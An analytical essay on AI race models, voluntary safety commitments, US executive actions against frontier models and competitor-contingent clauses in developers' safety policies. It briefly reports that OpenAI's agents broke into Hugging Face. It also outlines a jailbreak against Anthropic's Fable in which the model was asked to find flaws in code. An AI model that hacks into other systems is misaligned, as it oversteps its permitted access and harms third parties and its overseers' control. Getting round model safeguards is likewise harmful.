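When the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, a rule that forces developers to be safe leaves them worse off, which Han and colleagues count as over-regulation. Over-regulation can also happen in a long race, where the prize is so distant that the revenue from each round matters more than the prize. Suppose the chance of getting caught is 60 per cent, just enough to stop a developer from skipping safety when its rival is safe. Two compliant developers earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe developers would average 1.28 each, even allowing for the rounds in which they got caught. If the risk of disaster is below about 22 per cent, the enforcement has cost both compliant developers money. In such cases, Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring.

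But social welfare in the model is the average payoff of the developers. A disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's gains and, in an extension of the model, those of the other racers, but it doesn't hurt anyone outside the race. That may be reasonable when a product fails, but not when someone uses a stolen AI model to attack a hospital. Counting harm to the public would lower the 33 per cent threshold but leave the 78 per cent threshold unchanged, because developers would still copy whatever earns most. The range in which they race against everyone's interest would therefore be wider than in the model, and the range in which regulation does harm would be narrower.

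### Sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which safe developers can change their rivals' speed. A safe developer can slow an unsafe one, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, or speed up another safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either way it gives up some of its own speed, so the burden of enforcement falls on the developers that already comply.

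Sanctions reduce unsafe development over a wide range of conditions, even when they slow the punisher as much as its target. If they are strong enough to stop both developers, neither wins the prize, and safety has the advantage throughout the middle range. But sanctions that slow the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress unsafe development when the risk is low, which in this model is over-regulation.

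Rewards avoid that problem but must speed up the receiver more than they slow the giver. If a reward slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the receiver by 3, developers that give rewards have the advantage over unsafe ones when the risk of disaster is above 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent without rewards. Such developers remain rare, however, because a safe developer does better by accepting rewards and giving none. Han and colleagues prefer rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high.

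In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race in which developers choose whether to pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both sides make it. A developer that then breaks it faces a sanction, while one that refused to pledge may take risks freely. When the risk is low, most developers race without pledging. In much of the middle range of risk, the strategy that becomes the most common is to pledge, keep the pledge and punish rivals that break theirs.

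This strategy succeeds because developers who follow it act unsafely towards anyone who refuses to pledge, so a developer can't gain a slow, careful rival by refusing. Their pledge is a competitor-contingent commitment, and the model gives a reason to think that such commitments can spread. The drawback is that when a developer that pledges races one that refuses, both act unsafely. If the sanctions are weak, some developers also pledge and then cheat.

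Pledging can carry a cost in every round, but the model omits the cost of running an institution to punish violations, which Han and colleagues leave to future work. We therefore can't tell from their results whether an institution would enforce pledges more cheaply than the developers themselves. *Both eyes open* (2023) examines how governments might pay regulators. If regulators earn a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, they have no financial reason to improve their methods once companies behave safely. The alternative is to pay all regulators and treat the money as an investment in deterrence. The public then has to keep paying even when regulators find no violations, as in Immordino and Pagano's model.

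### How a low safety floor can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that contribute to the same product instead of competing. A creator builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can make the product safer, which increases the revenue they share.

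In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table uses the paper's equations and assumes the companies split the revenue equally. A floor on the creator is the minimum safety of the model it hands over, and a floor on the specialist is the minimum safety of the finished product.

| Floor on creator | Floor on specialist | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
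|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.4, the creator can stop contributing, because the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway. The creator loses 0.05 in revenue but saves about 0.06 in costs. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though both companies comply. In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor will reduce safety whenever the two companies share the revenue.

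Floors of 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the specialist double the product's safety and raise both companies' profits. The companies couldn't achieve this by a promise alone, because once the creator had added its 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised. Regulation makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

Regulating only one company loses part of this gain. With a floor of 0.5 on the creator alone, the specialist doesn't contribute more, so safety reaches only 0.75 and the creator is worse off than without regulation. With a floor of 1 on the specialist alone, safety reaches 1, but the creator contributes just enough to keep the specialist from quitting. The specialist makes no profit, and the two companies' combined profit is 0.41 instead of 0.50.

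This seems to contradict Viscusi and Zeckhauser's advice to lower a standard that can't be fully enforced, but they were worried about firms giving up on compliance. Laufer and colleagues assume penalties strict enough that nobody breaks the rules, and safety falls because one company leaves the safety work to the other. A regulator with limited powers can take account of both problems by setting a floor for each company slightly above what it would do unregulated. Laufer and colleagues prove that small enough increases leave both companies better off. These floors should also be fairly easy to enforce, since a company gains little by breaking a rule that requires only slightly more than it would do anyway. Regulators should avoid a weak rule that applies only to the companies adapting frontier models and not to the developers that train them.

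### Newer models of rivals

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising frontier developers would slow down without any government. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a firm that gets ahead of it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, holding back to let safety catch up is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A disclosure rule could therefore help even if it required no safeguards.

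In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical market size, they race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect that achieving it would leave them worse off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out what one developer's restraint would achieve. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. At full speed, each lab spends half its computing power this way and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If one lab cuts its share almost to zero, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per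 cent. If a common rule makes all three cut their shares almost to zero, the risk falls to 6 per cent. One lab acting alone thus achieves 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would, compared with about a sixth in the earlier example of three developers guarding their models, where the rivals didn't respond at all. But in Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up if the prize for winning is small relative to what every lab keeps whether or not it wins.

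Gan also shows how developers can comply with a standard and still undo part of its effect. If every lab must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety research instead of 5 per cent, the labs also put more into capabilities, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common limit on capability research would reduce the risk to 4 per cent. A promise by all the labs to observe that limit would not hold without enforcement, because each could gain by speeding up again.

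These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule still helps, but the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race with the payoffs in the first table above and a prize for the winner. The maximum risk of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. In a later exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to act unsafely after their rival had done so, and when they were falling behind. The analysis can't establish causes, and people playing online for small sums may behave differently from company boards,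 but the result fits the idea that one developer's non-compliance encourages others not to comply.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) centers on the cost of monitoring, which Han and colleagues left out. In the model, two countries agree to pause frontier development, but each is tempted to advance in secret. The agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could reach the frontier faster and the other would have less time to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring. In Gan's example, cooperation is possible for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

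## Pledges to the White House and the government's use of export controls

In Gan's model, an agreement lasts only as long as the parties can afford to monitor it. US federal policy on frontier AI has mostly lacked monitoring. Congress has not agreed on a law, so in 2023 and again in September 2026 the White House asked developers for written promises and set no penalty for breaking them. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing a rule that the company had broken.

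### The commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made the first pledges to the White House in July 2023. Eight more followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments. They would red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, guard unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

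The July text applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so a company that stayed a little behind the leaders had almost nothing to comply with. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The promises remained vague. In one, the companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, without specifying what would count as doing so.

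Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to write the missing tests themselves for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, so they split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to guard model weights, for example, has three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits which staff can access the weights. The team searched the documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

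OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, and the average was 53. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the others. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories did well because the promises already fitted how they ran their businesses. If so, a high score isn't evidence that signing changed anything.

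Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. The second-lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero. The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and got most of their points automatically. The other half still averaged 84 per cent.

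A company that cares only about money and faces no penalty will keep a promise when doing so costs little or helps sell the product. Some of the results fit this. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. But the low score for weight security doesn't fit well, because the weights are a developer's most valuable property and it has its own reasons to guard them.

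The more likely explanation is that the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and describing security measures can help someone steal the weights. Some signatories also had few weights to guard because they developed few models of their own. Wang and colleagues gave no credit without published proof, so their scoring has the opposite bias to the official air pollution figures that Heyes cited. True compliance on weight security may therefore be well above 17 per cent. The low score for rewards is harder to excuse, because a reward can't attract reports unless people know about it. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides some of the abuse.

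Nobody can determine how far the companies complied, because the White House created no way to check. It designed the commitments as if signing them were enough, and journalists and university researchers ended up doing the checking. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has met them, that governments tailor them to what each company does, and that companies report on what they have done after a set period, such as six months. Such a report would cost a company little.

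A promise made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check, because anyone can see whether a document has been published. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company could choose most of its framework's contents, but by late 2025 only 12 of the 20 had published one, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

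### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed new promises. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published them as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon, which had been among the six highest scorers on the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

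Under the accord, each company is to put technical controls on its models, have an internal team monitor them, bring in independent auditors, and have an independent committee of its board review progress. The controls should track a model's capabilities and its alignment, which is roughly whether it behaves as its developer intends. The people in charge of the controls should have enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. That had happened earlier in the year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

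Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody announced any means of enforcing it. He praised the companies' "self-policing" and said it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. He has a fair point about the difficulty of enforcement, but the accord relies on auditors, and outside auditors face the same complexity.

The four points had no dates at first. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December it agreed a timetable with the six companies, set out in *White House says AI labs will hire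 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The timetable names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Date | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
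| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

This is more precise than anything in the 2023 commitments, because a company has either hired an auditor or it hasn't. But the standards due in January are internal, the board meeting is only an aim, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A developer could meet every deadline with undemanding controls and an audit that was still under way years later.

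### Supporters and critics

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia denied that innovation and safety conflict and said that developers were "moving together as one". Both men run companies that might otherwise face regulation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has less at stake. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open.

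Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Han and colleagues' race model of voluntary pledges gives him some support. Some developers in the model pledged and then cheated when the sanctions were weak, and the accord has no sanctions.

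The accord could still work for developers who want to be careful and fear only that their rivals won't be. They need assurance more than threats, and an auditor can provide it if rivals learn what the auditor found. But in the simplest version of the race, assurance alone was enough only within a narrow range of risk. The accord is therefore reasonable if the six companies are mostly worried about each other, but it would work poorly if any of them expects to gain by cheating. Several of their leaders have backed calls to slow frontier development together, which suggests that the companies are at least partly worried about their rivals.

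Some enforcement may come from private lawsuits instead. Duball reports that a legal group and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. They argue that OpenAI broke a California law on computer fraud and that it can't defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits give developers a reason to take care, but plaintiffs have to pay for them and usually can't sue until someone has been hurt. The courts also haven't settled which laws apply, so developers have little idea how much care is enough.

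### The order of June 2026

Trump had tried another voluntary scheme earlier in the year, after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, had formidable hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order he signed on 2 June, makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. They may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they select with the government. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

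The order allows for partial compliance only by letting developers decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work because the order relies on existing budgets. The only cost the order assigns is that of its own publication, which the Department of War is to pay.

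Legal scholars and advocates criticised the order for different reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that it sets out the basic structure of a workable regime but fails to make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Events over the next three weeks gave some support to both criticisms.

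### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a government letter requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models share the same underlying capabilities, but Fable was for general use and had more safeguards. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut both models down for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

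The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. By its account, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing it this way, and the government has not published its own account.

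Anthropic also objects more generally to the standard the government seemed to be asking for. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, and it says that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if it became the industry standard. If that is right, the implied standard fails whether we assume full compliance or allow for enforcement costs, because even willing developers can't meet it. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it asked for a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

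The government also did not state the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms that export chips or chipmaking equipment to China, naming particular customers. It had never before used one to keep a product from every foreigner.

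Anthropic restored access in stages. On 27 June it announced that the government would let it restore Mythos to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, as MeriTalk reported. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic promised to give the government models to test before release and to assign research teams to its concerns, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. By Anthropic's account, government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to tell what standard the earlier safeguards had failed.

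The enforcement was quick and took few government resources. The models went offline the same day, and unlike a fine, the sanction didn't depend on what Anthropic could afford to pay. It also showed that the government was willing to hurt a leading American developer, at least for a few weeks. The burden fell on Anthropic and on customers who lost a product without warning. Enforcers' mistakes are also a cost of enforcement, and if Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is accurate, the withdrawal was a serious mistake. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, because the evidence is still secret.

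### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned a general release, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, introduced the change as "bad news". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

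No law obliged OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen a rival lose its best models for two weeks, and a short delay was minor by comparison. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. In the economists' terms, the expected penalty for refusing a request had risen for every developer, although the Commerce Department had acted against only one.

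Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without authority from Congress. He grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries that secrecy lets an administration name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or hold back one company's model while its competitor's goes on sale. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

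"Licensing" may be too generous a term for this arrangement, because its requirements aren't public. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest developers met officials at the White House in early August and agreed to the framework that the June order had called for. It also reported that the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework and that smaller labs are unhappy about that. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, or whether participating developers may share their models with other governments. Some in the industry had begun to wish for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

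One known gap in the framework is that it leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist as saying that the framework was never going to be the right tool for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Because the scheme depends on cooperation, it reaches the developers who are easiest to reach. That may be sensible, since the cost of making a Chinese laboratory comply would be enormous, but it delays American developers without delaying some of their competitors.

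### Complying with an unwritten rule

A developer in this position can comply with a letter or request once it arrives, but it can only guess in advance at a standard it hasn't seen. The earlier illustration of a standard under a lump-sum penalty shows the effect of guessing. In that illustration, *a* units of safety cost a developer *c* × *a*², with *c* spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a developer that missed the standard expected a penalty of 4.

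Suppose the regulator keeps its standard secret, and developers think it equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. A developer that provides *a* units of safety falls short with probability 1 − *a*/4, so its expected penalty is 4 × (1 − *a*/4), or 4 − *a*. Each further unit reduces the expected penalty by 1 and costs the developer about 2*ca*. It therefore stops at *a* = 1/(2*c*) or *a* = 4, whichever is smaller.

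| What developers believe | Average safety | Safety of the developer with the highest costs |
|---|---|---|
| The standard is 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The standard is 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The standard is somewhere from 0 to 4 | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, but half of all penalties have nothing to do with safety | 0.94 | 0.25 |

Keeping the standard secret works better than publishing one that is too strict, because developers who would have given up on a standard of 4 still hope that a partial effort will be enough. It works worse than publishing a standard that everyone can afford to meet. Compared with a known standard of 2, developers with low costs do more, in case the secret standard is higher, and those with high costs do less. The extra effort doesn't make up for the lost effort if most of the danger comes from the least careful developer.

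The last row matters because developers respond to what they believe about the government's motives. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security notes that the government didn't explain why it singled out Anthropic's models in June, and that some people suspected it of targeting the company. Whether or not they were right, a developer that shares the suspicion will think that safety work protects it less than it seemed to, and that good relations with officials protect it more. In the illustration, average safety then falls below even the level under the overly strict published rule.

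There is a case for some secrecy, because regulated firms find ways around rules they can read, as the banks did in Moen's example, and a published test of hacking ability would show developers what to train for and attackers what to try. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts this and proposes that the government publish the kinds of AI capability that trigger a review but keep the tests secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades. They have stated publicly how long an encryption key or how fast a computer could be before a company needed permission, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

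A published trigger has its own weaknesses. Several laws and bills have used the amount of computing power that goes into training, which a developer knows in advance. But developers can stay just below such a threshold, and further training that takes little computing power can make a model more dangerous without crossing it. De Mooy would therefore use computing power only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities. She would also have the review end by a fixed date, after which the developer could release the model unless the government cited a legal power to stop it. A developer that disagreed with a decision would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority.

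These procedures would take up government time and somewhat limit its freedom of action, which is presumably why it has not offered them. They would also let a developer find out what the rule requires and show that it has complied. The companies have started on part of this work themselves. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. If the government adopted such a scale, a developer could know before a release how serious a flaw would have to be to justify a recall.

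## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

The September accord calls for six companies to adopt internal standards by January 2027, but most frontier developers already have safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in 2023. The companies wrote these frameworks without knowing what their rivals would do, and several reserved the right to do less if rivals were less careful.

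### METR's escape clause

In 2023 METR and Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, promoted safety frameworks called "responsible scaling policies". Careful developers might slow down to put the required protections in place while careless ones went ahead as fast as they could, so METR suggested an escape clause.

Under METR's clause, a developer could keep training more capable models without the protections if it thought the risk from its rivals' work was unacceptably high and it had tried every other way to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep pressing for immediate limits on every developer, itself included.

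A company that has told the government its own models are dangerous can expect hard questions from investors and courts, so it has a reason to try the protections before using the clause. The clause also leaves some duties in place after a rival defects, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, which makes it less fragile than one that frees a developer from every duty. But METR did not assign anyone to judge whether a developer had exhausted the alternatives.

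*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how Anthropic's own exception grew broader. In 2023 Anthropic reserved it for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, it could also cover an ordinary competitor that had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

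### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI also added a clause to its safety policy that lets it lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that such a release has happened and has changed the risks. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the AI race, responded that the race to the bottom was speeding up.

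Whether he is right depends partly on how the risks from different developers combine. Suppose a rival has a 50 per cent chance of losing its model to thieves and OpenAI has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one theft is then 55 per cent. If OpenAI let its own risk rise to 45 per cent, it would still be more careful than the rival, but the combined chance would rise to 72.5 per cent. If OpenAI assessed that increase honestly, it would rule out the change. With four such rivals, the same change would raise the combined chance only from 94.4 to 96.6 per cent, and OpenAI might well decide that this wasn't a meaningful addition. If a thief always picks the weakest target, the change adds no risk. The clause therefore restrains OpenAI least when most of its rivals have defected, and OpenAI does the assessment itself.

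Google DeepMind's and Meta's policies also depend on other developers, though less visibly. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards for the whole industry because they do much less good unless everyone adopts them. It warns that its own adoption may depend on what others do. Meta's framework of February 2025 has no such clause, but Meta reserved its strictest measures for models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A Meta model would no longer meet that condition once a rival had released a model that could do the same.

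### What Anthropic used to promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same, with the exception just described. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the model had passed that threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. Otherwise the company would pause. In effect, Anthropic followed the rule it would have wanted every developer to follow.

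Anthropic mostly kept to its policy while doing so was manageable. In May 2025 it could no longer make a good case that its newest model wouldn't help a novice make biological weapons, so it activated safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic says that the burden was reasonable, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. The lapses that Anthropic reported after the first year were small, such as finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others.

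In the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that the safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks at that level. That may be right, but a developer that writes and amends its own standard can meet it either by improving its security or by lowering the standard.

The next level was much harder to meet. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, says people generally took it to require protection against state-backed thieves, and that Anthropic's leaders thought models might well need this within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve it in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be much the same.

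The tests were also becoming harder to interpret. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and replaced its safety policy two weeks later.

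### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones may take the lead. It also says it had hoped its thresholds would produce agreement about the dangers, but they mostly didn't. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take longer, and more powerful models come out before they finish. Meanwhile, the US government has turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

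The two sets of measures hardly differ at the less demanding thresholds. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation on biological weapons that a novice could make, though it doesn't guarantee this. The measures differ most at the threshold for automated research, which a developer reaches when AI can replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Risk | What Anthropic plans to do whatever rivals do | What it recommends that every frontier developer show |
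|---|---|---|
| Misuse or theft by outsiders | Complete ambitious research projects on security; become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined | No user or thief becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state |
| Misuse by insiders | Keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour | Even a malicious employee with full access gets no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
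| Models with dangerous goals | Systematically test how its models behave and examine their inner workings | The models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

The middle column lists mostly work to be done, and the right-hand column lists results. Anthropic could complete every research project on security and still have a model that a foreign state can steal. It concedes this gap by declining to guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. But outsiders can check most of the plans. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal for finding jailbreaks on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared the system's results with those from bug bounties on its biological weapons filters.

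The recommended level of security also depends on who complies. Anthropic thinks that security would probably have to be roughly at RAND's SL4, one level below the top, and stop the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime needn't guard against theft by each other. Each country or company that joins therefore lowers the cost of compliance for the others, so a standard that looks too expensive when only some comply might be affordable if everyone did.

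Anthropic also kept something like METR's escape clause. If it concludes that the industry's models pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that rivals create anyway, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and describe what it has done to promote regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. METR wanted a developer to exhaust the alternatives before going ahead, whereas Anthropic has to describe its efforts, which could be modest.

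### Three promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy contains Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments. A "highly capable" model here means one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as long as necessary unless it loses its significant lead |
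| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
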